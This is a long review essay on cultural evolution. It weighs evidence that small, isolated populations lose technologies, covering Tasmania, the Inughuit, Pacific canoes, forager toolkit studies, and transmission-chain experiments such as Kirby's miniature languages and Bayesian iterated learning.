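No group in the table has hundreds of tools, and the Tasmanians are close to the others in number of tools. But the Arrernte tools had nearly three times as many parts as the Tasmanian ones, and the Pitapita tools more than four times as many, so it is hard to accept Collard and colleagues' claim that counting parts makes no big difference.

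The Tiwi had as many tools as the Tasmanians, with slightly fewer parts. They lived on two islands 50 km off Australia's north coast and numbered about 5,500 when Europeans arrived. They had had little contact with the mainland, which they apparently believed to be the land of the dead. Henrich therefore counts their low score as support for the model. But five peoples are too few to separate the effect of isolation from that of climate or diet.

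Even the evidence about fish is disputed. Everett Bassett has argued that the fish remains at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered there, since the fish are of the sizes and kinds that seals eat. The remains come from about 30 species but don't include the fish that are easiest to spear. Henrich takes this as a sign that people used traps, but on Bassett's account it reflects only the seals' diet. Henrich's main reply is that seal bones continue into the later layers and fish bones do not. The historian Rebe Taylor has challenged the claim that Tasmanians stopped eating fish, citing historical records that suggest some did eat it when Europeans arrived. Collard and colleagues cite Bassett's and Taylor's arguments but concede that both have problems.

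Henrich says his argument does not depend on fishing, because it would be just as puzzling if people on such an island had never learned to fish. But the absence of fishing would show knowledge decaying between generations only if people had once known how to fish and failed to pass it on. Without the evidence from fishing, the direct evidence of loss is little more than the bone tools.

When Henrich and colleagues answered the critique of the model in 2016, they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper because it needed a detailed review. It is unclear whether they ever published one. They added that the theory depends little on Tasmania, since it is one case among many and laboratory experiments also support the theory. That may be true, but their reply did not answer the archaeological objections about Tasmania, the case for which Henrich designed the model.

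### Reasons to give something up

People also stop doing things that are no longer worth the effort, which is how several archaeologists explain the Tasmanian changes. Allen argued that giving up fish made sense where seals and muttonbirds (fat seabirds) were plentiful. Vanderwal suggested that grease and ochre protected people from the weather better than clothing did as the climate cooled. Claes Andersson and Dwight Read point out that fish contain no carbohydrate and that seals and shellfish already supplied enough protein, so fishing may have been wasted work. Collard and colleagues add a parallel from Britain, where the first farmers ate no seafood, even on the coast, while their population seems to have been growing fast.

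Henrich objects that such explanations usually address only one loss, most often that of fishing. A complete account would have to show that bone tools, barbed spears, durable boats, paddles, winter clothing, nets, snares and every method of catching fish were all bad choices, in every part of Tasmania, for thousands of years. He also argues that people in similar places should have made similar choices. If a cooler climate made clothing useless, it is odd that Tasmanians seem to have worn warm clothing through the much colder ice age.

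Henrich mainly compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Tierra del Fuego lies about ten degrees further south than southern Tasmania, with cold winds and similar vegetation, and its peoples also moved around in small bands and lived on seals, birds, shellfish and land animals. Yet the Ona and the Yahgan fished with baited lines, nets and barbed spears, and hunted with bows, slings, snares and harpoons. They rubbed grease on themselves as the Tasmanians did, but also wore sewn capes, leggings and moccasins. Making one kind of arrow took fourteen steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials.

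There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians. The Fuegians' basket weaving, cradles and clothing resembled those used along the coast of Chile, so ideas were evidently reaching them from the north. But they lacked some things that their northern neighbours or many Inuit groups had, including fishhooks, pottery, axes and drills. Henrich attributes this to their partial isolation.

The comparison with Tierra del Fuego makes it hard to believe that people living by a cold sea have no use for fishing gear or warm clothes. It is much weaker evidence for Henrich's own explanation, because the Fuegians differed from the Tasmanians in numbers, outside contact and climate all at once. Tierra del Fuego is colder than Tasmania, so good clothing and reliable weapons were worth more there. The bow is also a poor example of something the Tasmanians might have lost, since almost nobody on the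 Australian mainland used one either.

### The kayaks of northwest Greenland

The Polar Inuit, who call themselves Inughuit, lost technologies much more recently. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich report in *The cultural niche* that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, who knew the most. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, or the pronged fishing spears called leisters. Around 1862, Inuit migrants from Baffin Island reached them and showed them how to make all three.

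Boyd and colleagues give several reasons to think that the tools would have been useful all along. The Inughuit population fell while the tools were missing and grew after the tools returned, and people adopted them as soon as someone could teach them how. Inughuit kayaks from around 1900 resembled the broad kayaks of Baffin Island more than the slender ones of West Greenland, which suggests that the Inughuit learned the design from the newcomers rather than reconstructing it from memory. They had known that kayaks existed and roughly what they were for, but that knowledge had not been enough for them to start making kayaks again.

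If this account is right, the Inughuit case is the clearest evidence that a small population can lose a skill it still needs. It differs from Henrich's model, in which skills decline gradually through imperfect copying over generations. The Inughuit who knew how to build kayaks died before they had taught enough others, and a single group of visitors could restore the skill within a few years.

The dates are less secure than this account suggests. Archaeologists had generally believed that the Inughuit lost kayaks some time before the nineteenth century, which already conflicts with blaming an epidemic in the 1820s. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) re-examines a kayak found in 1921 at Morris Bay in Washington Land, where the Inughuit are the nearest Inuit group. Kayaks rarely survive in the ground. Radiocarbon dating of pieces of caribou antler from this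 one gave a surprisingly recent date, and the study concludes that the Inughuit had developed their own tradition of kayaking and practised it until shortly before the colonial period.

A recent date fits a sudden loss, such as one caused by an epidemic, better than a long decline. It means that the loss was not part of a gradual withdrawal from hunting at sea over many centuries, and it makes the length of the gap uncertain. One kayak also cannot show how many people were still building kayaks, or whether some families had stopped earlier than others.

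Some archaeologists blame a shortage of wood instead. During the Little Ice Age, a cold period that lasted into the nineteenth century, less driftwood for kayak frames may have reached northwest Greenland. This explanation works less well for bows, which the Central Inuit made from horn and antler when they had no good wood. It also doesn't easily explain why the Inughuit resumed building kayaks as soon as the migrants arrived, unless visiting ships had eased the shortage by then. The two causes could also have worked together. If wood was scarce, fewer people would have been building kayaks, and an epidemic would have been more likely to kill them all.

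The Inughuit have kept the skill since then, and their hunters still harpoon narwhal from kayaks.

### Canoes and pots in the Pacific

In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers published *The Disappearance of Useful Arts*, an essay on Pacific islands where people had given up canoes, pottery or the bow and arrow. The loss of canoes was the most surprising, because nobody could have reached these islands without them.

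The Torres Islands are a small, remote group at the northern end of Vanuatu. When Rivers worked in the region, the islanders had only crude bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy for travel beyond the group. Archaeological evidence shows that people in the region had once travelled regularly between islands. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands had also lost the skill of building canoes and gone without them for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century, those on the largest island were gradually relearning it, but their new canoes were cruder than the old ones and could not leave the local group either. Rivers reported a similar change on Mangareva, more than 6,000 km to the east, where rafts had replaced sea-going canoes.

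Pottery is firmer evidence of loss than canoes are, because fired clay lasts. Archaeologists have found ancient pottery fragments in Samoa, for example, but Samoans were not making pots when Europeans arrived.

Rivers considered practical explanations for these losses, such as a lack of materials or the arrival of something better, but found that they explained too few cases. The islands that had lost canoes, for example, had suitable wood. He also proposed social and religious causes. In much of the Pacific, only a small group of specialists, often from particular families, built canoes, and they did not share what they knew. War, disease or one accident at sea could kill them all. Canoe building was the one skill that connected an island with the rest of the world, but even on an island of several thousand people, the effective population for that skill might be five or six.

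According to the religious explanation, a finished canoe required rites as well as carpentry, and people believed that one made without the rites exposed its crew to supernatural danger. If everyone who knew the rites died, others might still be able to shape a hull, but they would have no reason to build a boat that nobody dared to board. They would have lost the rites rather than the manual skill, and an archaeologist who found only the later rafts could not tell which.

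Rivers arrived after the events and had to infer their causes. As Henrich acknowledges, the evidence is not detailed enough to favour any one model. But it does show that Tasmania was not unique, and that people can struggle to recover a lost skill even when they badly need it.

People can also recover a lost technology from records. Rex Greeno, a Tasmanian Aboriginal elder, used early historical information to build a 4.7-metre bark canoe after colonisation had ended the practice of making them. The French artist Charles-Alexandre Lesueur had drawn one in 1802. People with neither such records nor neighbours who still have the skill must reinvent it.

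### Telling the causes apart

The possible causes should leave different traces. If experts die suddenly, several unrelated skills may vanish together, and these would be skills that few people knew, not necessarily the hardest. If copying gradually loses information, quality should decline over many generations, with difficult skills disappearing before easy ones. People may also abandon a technology, however easy it is to make, because they no longer need it or have come to think it wrong or dangerous.

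Henrich argues that if losses happen by chance, the archaeological record should show different technologies disappearing and returning, because people can reinvent what they lose. In Tasmania, the bone tools never came back. Henrich concludes that something was working steadily against complex skills. A lasting change in what people needed would also have kept the tools from returning.

The speed of a change can help show whether people forgot a technology or chose to give it up. About 950 years ago, people on the central coast of California began to switch from nets to hooks and lines, which catch less food in the same amount of time. The archaeologists Brian Codding and Terry Jones, whose study Collard and colleagues describe, reasoned that people who were forgetting how to use nets would have gone back slowly to an older method. If nets were no longer worth using, people would have switched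 quickly to something new. The change was rapid, and the hooks were of a new type. Net fishing takes a team, and the population had become sparser, so Codding and Jones concluded that fishing alone had become the better choice.

The same test is inconclusive in Tasmania. Bone tools declined there over about 4,000 years, as they would if each generation had copied a little worse than the last. But people's need for the tools could have declined just as slowly, and no new tool replaced them that might show what people preferred. The skills that survived are better evidence, and on the whole they weigh against a shortage of learners as the explanation.

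Deliberate abandonment is the hardest cause to establish, because beliefs seldom leave physical traces. The Dorset people, who lived in Arctic Canada and Greenland before the ancestors of today's Inuit arrived, had neither bows nor drills, although their predecessors had both. They gouged the holes in their bone needles by hand, which was far more work. The archaeologist Robert McGhee has suggested that they associated the spinning drill with the winds that bring storms, and gave it up to prevent storms. This is a guess, but Dorset people lived across such a huge area that it seems unlikely everyone who could make a drill died at once.

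Henrich's explanation is difficult to disprove from archaeological records. In his model, reinvented skills fade again, perhaps before they become common enough for archaeologists to find, so a skill that vanished once would leave the same evidence as one that people reinvented ten times. The population size is also uncertain. The usual figure of 4,000 Tasmanians is an estimate for when Europeans arrived. One study suggests that it may be too low, because Tasmanians differed less genetically from Aboriginal people in Victoria than would be expected if so small a population had been isolated. There is no direct count for the period when the bone tools disappeared.

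Researchers also chose these cases because the people had lost a technology. Rivers's essay would not have included an isolated people who kept all their skills. Such peoples exist. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that Read has used small populations with highly complex technologies as evidence against Henrich's model. Three or four cases of loss can show that knowledge sometimes decays in isolation, but they can't show how often this happens.

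## Population size and toolkits compared across societies

Researchers have compared many societies to test whether small populations tend to have simpler technology. Among farmers and herders, larger populations have richer toolkits, but studies of foragers, who live by hunting, fishing and gathering, have not found the same link.

### Counting tools and their parts

Most of these comparisons use a method that the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt published in the 1970s. Oswalt counted the tools that people use directly to get food and the physically distinct parts in each tool. A pointed digging stick has one part, while a spear with a wooden shaft, a stone point and a sinew binding has three.

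A museum specimen does not show how hard a tool was to learn to make. Henrich and colleagues regard Oswalt's counts as a reasonable substitute for a direct measure of this difficulty if extra parts make a tool harder to learn or remember. The counts do not measure how well a tool works, so a longer list of tools is only indirect evidence that knowledge has improved.

### Farmers and foragers

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing gear of ten island societies that fished and farmed, around the time of early European contact. They chose islands because earlier studies had used mainland peoples whose contact with their neighbours was unknown. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more parts per tool. The result held when Kline and Boyd allowed for the risk of food shortage and for how thoroughly anthropologists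 had studied each society, since researchers who stay longer record more tools. But ten societies are very few, and the data set records contact with other islands only as low or high, according to its description on RDocumentation.

Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found the same result in a larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which covered 40 farming and herding peoples in Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. They counted every tool used to produce food, including those for irrigation and for keeping birds off crops. Population size, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. Adding rainfall and temperature, as signs of how risky the food supply was, raised these figures only to 30% and 41%, and neither climate measure had a significant effect.

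Among foragers, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population size does. The archaeologist Robin Torrence had proposed that risk matters because people make specialised tools, which tend to have more parts, where failure is dangerous. The first forager study in the table below found that only temperature and plant productivity, both stand-ins for risk, predicted toolkit complexity. In the sample of 49 groups, larger populations had richer toolkits by some measures, but the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for risk and for how much people moved around.

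| Societies or period | What researchers counted | Population effect? | What best explained the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fishing and farming societies, Oceania | Fishing gear and parts per tool | Yes | Population |
| 40 farming and herding societies, several continents | Food tools and their parts | Yes | Population |
| 20 forager groups, worldwide | Food tools and their parts | No | Risk |
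| The same 20 groups, reanalysed | The same, with extra measures | No | Risk, then mobility |
| 49 forager groups, several continents | Food tools and their parts | No | Risk |
| 85 forager groups, western North America | All material items and techniques | No | Risk |
| Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | Types of stone point | No | Global temperature |
| Central California, about 950 to 700 years ago | Switch from nets to hooks | No | Lower returns from net fishing |

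### Two studies against six

In 2016, Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies as adequate tests, meaning that each weighed population size against at least one other possible cause. Two supported an effect of population size and six did not. In their review the same year, Collard and colleagues concluded that archaeologists had no grounds for using population size to explain changes among ancient foragers.

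The count of studies is less lopsided than it looks. Henrich and colleagues point out that three of the six negative studies use the same or very similar data, so the six represent only four separate data sets. They also object that the Californian study of nets and hooks contains no real test, and excluding it leaves three.

A study can also miss an effect that exists. Among the 40 farming and herding peoples, the correlation between population and number of tools was 0.52. If the correlation were just as strong among foragers, a study of 20 groups would still miss it about one time in three, while a study of 85 groups would almost never miss it. But if each doubling of population adds the same amount of skill in every society, as in Henrich's model, the correlation would probably be weaker among foragers because their populations span fewer doublings. The forager groups range from about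 90 to 12,000 people, or about seven doublings, while the farming and herding peoples range from a few thousand to tens of millions, or about twelve.

Collard and colleagues suggest other explanations for the contrast. Population size may matter only above roughly 12,000 people, or foragers may make up for small numbers with stronger customs of sharing information. Producing food may also change which pressures shape a toolkit.

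Neither of the studies with positive results controlled for specialisation, which is a serious gap. Vaesen and colleagues note that larger societies usually have more specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who can master difficult crafts because they don't have to learn everything else. Specialisation could therefore enrich a toolkit even while it reduces the number of people who practise each craft. If the benefit of having more people levels off at around 250, as in Vaesen's simulation, copying alone cannot explain why peoples of ten million have more tools than peoples of ten thousand.

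Henrich and colleagues reply that specialisation is itself a result of accumulating knowledge, since people divide up the work when there is too much for one person to learn. They add an example from the ancient Levant, studied by the archaeologist Valentine Roux. In the fifth and third millennia BCE, a few potters attached to the elite made vessels on a wheel, which was more efficient than the usual hand-building. In both periods, the technique disappeared when upheavals ruined the elite. It became permanent only later, once enough potters knew it.

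### Whose knowledge a census counts

The main objection to the forager studies is that they use census population when the theory concerns effective population, which includes any neighbours from whom people learn. The sample of 85 groups from western North America includes nine Shoshone and four Paiute groups as separate cases, although Shoshone groups married one another, raided together and met for yearly rituals. In northern California, the Yurok, Karok and Hupa used the same shell money, most of which came from what is now British Columbia. Henrich and colleagues say that treating such groups as separate populations is like counting the tools in different American cities and expecting the bigger cities to have more kinds.

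The census figures are also doubtful. Nearly all the forager comparisons take them from a 2001 compilation by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. Henrich and colleagues compared Binford's numbers for 15 Californian groups with those of another researcher, Martin Baumhoff, who had looked for actual counts, and only one matched. For the North Foothills Yokuts, Binford gives 360 people and Baumhoff gives 3,900. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two sets is only about 0.3, although it rises to about 0.8 without the two worst mismatches. Random errors of this size would make any real link between population and tools look weaker.

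One of Collard and colleagues' answers is that they obtained most of the forager figures in the same way as the figures for farmers, which did show an effect. This is only partly convincing, because the farming sample consists mostly of distinct peoples with their own languages and territories, some of them on islands. A census of these peoples therefore comes closer to the number of people who share knowledge than it does for foragers.

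Their other answer is that foragers have more complex toolkits in less productive places, where there are generally fewer people. They argue that census errors could be hiding a population effect only if the true populations were larger in poorer environments. But this follows only if population alone is supposed to explain toolkits. Scarcity could give people more reason to make elaborate tools while small populations made those tools harder to keep, and a badly measured population would then show no effect in the results.

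People in poor environments may also be less isolated than their low density suggests, because they travel more. *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, a study of rock art around the world, assumes that encounters between people rise with the square root of population density, so a region with a hundredth of the density would have a tenth of the encounters. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this assumption is relatively weak.

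### What would count against the reply

Effective population is a plausible explanation, but it could explain away any negative result, because unrecorded contact is always possible. In the simulation in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023), an isolated population of 200 people keeps about 40 tools. If it occasionally exchanges migrants with a population of 400, it keeps about 135, of which 55 are not found among its neighbours at that moment. The real benefit is probably smaller, because doubling an isolated population in this model quadruples its tools, a much steeper effect than in Henrich's model. Still, contact too rare for archaeologists to detect could affect the size of a toolkit.

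The same model makes the reply testable. Ben-Oren and colleagues expect census size to predict the number of tools where groups are isolated enough to lose borrowed tools between contacts, or where all groups have similar amounts of contact. If census size clearly failed to predict the number of tools in such places, that would count against the theory. The ten societies in Oceania come close to these conditions, and the prediction held there.

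Dwight Read offers a counterexample in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*. The Polar Inuit and the Angmaksalik Inuit of east Greenland each had only a few hundred people to learn from, yet both made complex implements. This is hard to reconcile with any model in which population size alone determines how complex tools are. But the Polar Inuit had also gone without kayaks for a time, so their history provides evidence both for and against an effect of population size.

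Languages allow another test, because groups that can't understand each other borrow fewer words than tools. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of Polynesian languages by Lindell Bromham and others, in which larger populations gained words faster and smaller ones lost them faster. This fits the idea that larger populations are better at keeping what they know. It is weaker evidence that they improve on it, because a new word is not necessarily better than the one it replaces.

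### Tracing the connections

A more direct approach is to measure contact between groups and see whether tools spread between them. Henrich and colleagues criticise an earlier attempt by Collard's team, which compared how far apart groups lived with how many tools each had, because two groups could have twenty tools each without having any in common. The proportion of tools they share is a better measure. Using it, the archaeologists Peter Jordan and Stephen Shennan found that neighbouring peoples in western North America had more similar toolkits, even after allowing for their environments.

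Padilla-Iglesias, Blanco-Portillo and colleagues (2024) got a different result for food tools in *Deep history of cultural and linguistic evolution among Central African hunter-gatherers*. They studied ten forager groups in the Congo Basin, some of them 2,000 km apart. They recorded which of 44 types of musical instrument and 40 types of food tool each group had, and used the DNA of 382 people as a record of past contact. For every pair of groups, they compared how similar the cultures were with how similar the genes and environments were and how far apart the groups lived.

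Groups with closer genetic ties had more similar instruments, with a correlation of 0.42 after the researchers removed DNA inherited from neighbouring farmers. The correlation stayed the same when they also removed segments that forager groups had exchanged within roughly the last 2,500 years, which suggests the connection is old. Shared vocabulary also supports this, because the Aka and Baka have 15 instrument names in common even though they speak very different languages, both acquired from farmers. The researchers suggest that instruments spread at rituals where people from distant groups met and looked for spouses.

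Food tools correlated with the environment (0.48) but had no significant link to genes or distance. Fish hooks, for example, occurred only among the Baka and the Bedzan, who live far apart but rely equally on food from the water. The groups with the most food tools did not have the most instruments, although they might be expected to if better connections enriched every part of a culture.

This is a problem for the claim that unmeasured contact explains the negative results for foragers. These groups were in contact for thousands of years, yet the correlation between their food tools and their genes was not statistically significant. However, it was 0.31, not far below the one for instruments, and with only ten groups a real link could easily fall short of significance. The researchers also recorded only whether a group had a type of tool, so if every group had spears and some learned a better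 design from their neighbours, the data would not show it. The safer conclusion is that the effective population can differ from one kind of knowledge to another. For example, someone may have a thousand people to learn music from but only a few dozen to learn fishing from.

Knowledge can also be spread across linked camps so that no single person has all of it. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes the BaYaka, foragers in the same region, who use 32 medicinal plants. No individual in the study knew them all.

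Chimpanzees are a simpler case, since females usually leave the group they were born in and may take skills with them. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) combined records of chimpanzee behaviour with genetic evidence of past migration. Some chimpanzees use sets of several tools together, while others elsewhere use only simpler versions, mostly single components of those sets. According to the University of Zurich's research summary, *chimpanzee culture*, female migration had linked the places with complex sets to those with simpler versions. This suggests that chimpanzees built the complex sets by adding to simpler ones that migrants had carried.

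The chimpanzee evidence bears more directly on the mechanism than a population count does, because it links particular tools to particular routes. It doesn't show that a larger population produces more complex tools, and the researchers found only a few cases of accumulation.

### Tools that feed more people

Even a perfect correlation between population and tools would not show which caused the other. Better tools produce more food, which supports more people. The problem is especially clear in the farming study, because its tool count includes irrigation equipment, which can raise harvests and therefore population. Adam Powell and his co-authors acknowledged in 2009 that new skills might in turn affect population density, but did not include this in their model.

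A rich maritime toolkit could be a cause of high contact as well as a result of it, because islanders with good boats can visit their neighbours more often. Archaeologists usually attribute the growth of long-distance transport in the Upper Palaeolithic to changes in population, subsistence or culture. *Greater than the sum of its parts*, a 2017 modelling study, proposes that contact between populations may itself have driven cultural change. Both explanations could be true, with contact and cultural change reinforcing each other.

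Timing could help test whether population growth led to new tools and art, since a cause has to come before its effect. Powell and colleagues used genetic data to estimate when each region of the world reached the population density that Europe had when new tools and art spread there. In sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, similar tools and art appeared at about the predicted time, but in much of Asia there was a long gap between the predicted time and their appearance. Later estimates from whole genomes fit worse. Collard and colleagues report that these estimates indicate the new practices appeared in Africa while populations were shrinking and in Europe when population was at a historic low. The two sets of estimates disagree too much to settle the order of events, though the later set doesn't support the idea that population growth came first.

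Researchers can separate cause from effect more easily when something outside a society changes its population size or its contact with other groups, as the rising sea did in Tasmania. Such events are rare, and their effects are hard to reconstruct thousands of years later. In a laboratory, experimenters can choose how many people each learner can copy.

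## Chains of learners with nothing to test the copy

Experimenters can also set up chains of learners in which nothing tests what each learner passes on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported such experiments in his 1932 book *Remembering*. One person read an unfamiliar text and wrote it out from memory, a second person read that version and did the same, and so on. An experiment like this, in which each participant learns from the previous one's output, is called a *transmission chain*. Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that British readers found strange. It became shorter and more familiar as it passed along the chain, and the ghosts soon dropped out. In a similar chain of drawings, a stylised Egyptian owl turned into a cat.

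Bartlett concluded that the material had drifted towards what people already expected. This is plausible, but he had not measured anyone's expectations beforehand, and it is easy to find expectations that fit a story after it has changed.

### Why a chain settles on the learners' prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where a chain ends up if its members reason by the rules of probability. Each learner begins with a prior, which gives every possible language a probability, and then hears some utterances. For each language, the learner multiplies the prior probability by the chance that a speaker of that language would produce those utterances. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the learner's *posterior*. The learner then picks a language at random, with each language's chance of being picked equal to its posterior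 probability. In many experiments, people match their choices to probabilities in this way. The learner then speaks the chosen language to the next learner.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that, in the long run, the chance of a learner speaking a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the starting language and however much each learner hears.

Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner's prior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Each learner hears one utterance, which points to the speaker's real language 90% of the time. An utterance that points to A raises the probability of A to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. One that points to B lowers it to 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14. A learner whose teacher speaks A therefore adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.14, or about 0.85. If the teacher speaks B, the probability of adopting A is about 0.22.

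The table shows the chance that a learner speaks A, given the first speaker's language. It also includes a chain with clearer speech, in which utterances are right 99% of the time.

| Learners after the first speaker | 90% right, first spoke A | 90% right, first spoke B | 99% right, first spoke A | 99% right, first spoke B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
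| 10 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Clearer speech slows the drift but does not change its endpoint. At 60%, the changes cancel out because about 9% of learners switch from A to B in each generation and about 9% switch from B to A. The general proof rests on the same balance. If the languages' frequencies already match the prior, learners hear, on average, the mixture of utterances they expected, so on average their beliefs do not change. Griffiths and Kalish also explain informally that the first speaker's data enter the chain once, while the prior affects every learner.

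The theorem assumes that learners share one prior and that a chain can get from any language to any other. If no utterance could mislead and the languages had nothing in common, the chain would keep its first language forever, whether or not it was a good one. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes work by Navarro and others in which the stronger biases tend to prevail when learners with different biases share a chain. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews other variants, with different population sizes or more structure in what there is to talk about. In most of them, the prior influences the outcome but doesn't match it exactly.

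### Learners who pick the most probable answer

The result changes if learners always adopt the most probable language instead of drawing one at random. In the example, they adopt the language the utterance indicates. They are wrong 10% of the time, whichever language the previous learner spoke, so in the long run half of them speak A and their preference for A has no effect.

But suppose that half of all utterances are the same in both languages. A learner who hears one of these must rely on the prior, and so always picks A. A learner whose teacher speaks B now learns A 55% of the time, while one whose teacher speaks A learns B 5% of the time. In the long run, about 92% speak A. The share is the same whether the prior is 0.51 or 0.89, because the prior only breaks ties. Above 0.9, one utterance can't outweigh the prior, and everyone speaks A.

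Learners of this kind can therefore turn a slight preference into a near-universal habit. In the models Kirby reviews, the effect grows as each learner receives less data. So a feature shared by nearly all languages need not reflect a strong constraint in the human mind, since a weak bias acting over many generations could produce it.

### What happens in chains of people

Kalish and two colleagues tested the theorem's prediction in 2007 on 288 psychology students. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar, guessed the height of a matching vertical bar, and then saw the right answer. After 50 trials, the student took a test without feedback, and the next student in the chain trained on those answers. Each chain had nine students. Eight chains started from each of four rules: the vertical bar's height increased with the horizontal bar's length, decreased with it, followed a U-shaped curve,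 or was paired with it at random.

Of the 24 chains that started with something other than "longer means taller", 20 ended with it, mostly within a few generations. Three ended with "longer means shorter" and one never settled. Earlier experiments had shown that people guess "longer means taller" first and need the least training to learn it, so these researchers, unlike Bartlett, knew the bias before the chains began. The result also shows that untested copying could erase a true belief. If the first bar had stood for the vitamin A in someone's diet and the second for the resulting harm, the U-shaped rule would have been right, since too little and too much are both harmful, but the chains would still have lost it.

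Chains can also reproduce patterns found outside the laboratory. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) gave people labelled examples from invented systems of colour words and asked them to classify other colours. As the systems passed from person to person, they came to resemble the ways languages around the world divide up colours.

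The best-known experiments of this kind used miniature languages. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) made 27 pictures, each showing a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. Each picture had its own meaningless word in an "alien language". A participant studied 14 of the pictures with their words, then typed a word for each of the 27, including the 13 they had not seen. Those answers became the language the next participant learned. There were four chains of ten people. The participants did not know they were in a chain, and were trying to reproduce the language, not improve it.

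By the end, the number of words had fallen from 27 to between two and five. In one chain, *tuge* meant anything that moved horizontally, *poi* meant anything that spiralled, and the words for bouncing things depended on their shape. Copying errors fell steeply. In some chains, late participants gave every picture the same word as their predecessor had, although they had seen only about half of the words. But the language had become easy to learn by losing most of what it could express. It could not specify the red triangle, for example, and one participant supposed that colour must not matter to the aliens.

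In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues secretly removed ambiguity from the language each participant passed on. If a participant had used one word for several pictures, the next participant saw it with only one of them. This filter stood in for listeners' need to know which picture a speaker means. The instructions did not change, but the final languages had between 12 and 23 words. In one chain, the words developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement, so a learner could work out the word for a picture they had never seen.

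In *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task*, Beckner and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the 2008 data, which came from only four chains, and found that structure seemed to decline again after its initial rise, probably by chance. They then ran 24 chains online. Structure increased, as in the original experiment, and levelled off before the tenth generation.

*Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) replaced the artificial filter with real communication. Smith (2018) describes the experiment in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*. Pairs of people learned a language and used it to communicate, and the next pair learned from what they had produced. These chains developed structured languages. For comparison, other pairs kept using a language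 with each other, without newcomers. They mostly kept its arbitrary words, which worked well for them but would have been hard for anyone else to learn.

Learning by newcomers and use in communication therefore change a language in different ways. When newcomers learned a language but did not use it to communicate, as in the first experiment of 2008, it became too simple to be useful. Languages stayed useful but arbitrary when people communicated with them and no newcomers had to learn them. Words with reusable parts appeared when a language was both learned by newcomers and used to communicate, and Guo and colleagues have since found a similar contrast in language models. But Smith also describes pairs who simplified a language while using it, if they had had very little training in it beforehand.

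### When easier to learn also means better

A language that becomes easier to learn has improved in at least one respect, but a belief about the world that becomes easier to learn may not have. Suppose that there are two plants, A and B, and only B cures fever. The first healer knows this, but learners lean towards A by 60 to 40, perhaps because it smells more like medicine. Each healer gives the next a single recommendation, which the pupil understands correctly 90% of the time.

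This example works the same way as the two-language one and uses the same numbers. The tenth pupil has about a 41% chance of believing the right plant is the cure. If the first healer had been wrong, the chance would have been about 40%, so ten generations of teaching have preserved almost nothing of what the healer knew. If the cure had been A, around 60% of later healers would have been right, but only because their bias happened to favor the right plant.

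Suppose each healer also tries the plants once, and the result points to the right one 90% of the time. If the cure is B, about 76% of healers end up right, however the chain began. That is a large improvement, but 78% would be right with no teacher. Having a teacher lowers the figure because healers trust a recommendation as much as their own trial, even though about a quarter of their teachers are wrong. Prystawski and colleagues found the same weakness in chains whose messages carried too little information.

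A bias can also be accurate because it comes from experience. Griffiths and Kalish stress that a prior need not be innate and may include what a learner has found out elsewhere. For example, people may expect longer bars to go with taller ones because so many quantities rise together. In that case, an untested chain can correct a mistaken starting point with knowledge its members already had.

A young male zebra finch normally learns its song from an adult male. If it grows up without hearing one, it develops an abnormal song. Olga Fehér and colleagues reported in 2009 that when such birds became tutors, their pupils imitated the abnormal song but altered some of its features. The next pupils altered it further, and after three or four generations the song was close to that of wild finches. This happened both in a colony and among pairs of tutor and pupil kept in soundproof chambers, with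 no females to respond to the song.

The finches in the chambers recovered a song that none of them had heard. Natural selection had probably shaped what young finches find easy to learn, so the testing had happened in their ancestors' lifetimes. Natural selection could not have prepared people in this way for facts their ancestors never encountered, such as which of two unfamiliar plants cures a fever.

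### Is faithful copying what keeps culture stable?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and, later, Nicolas Claidière and Olivier Morin developed a general theory of culture, called *cultural attraction*, based on this kind of drift. In their view, people seldom copy one another closely. They pick up fragments and reconstruct the rest using what they already know and want. If their errors were random, traditions would soon disappear. Traditions last because people tend to change them towards the same forms, which the theory calls attractors. Someone who hears a version of "Little Red Riding Hood" in which the teller has forgotten to rescue the grandmother will probably rescue her in the next telling. Morin adds that a tradition can survive much poor copying if it is appealing enough for many people to repeat it often.

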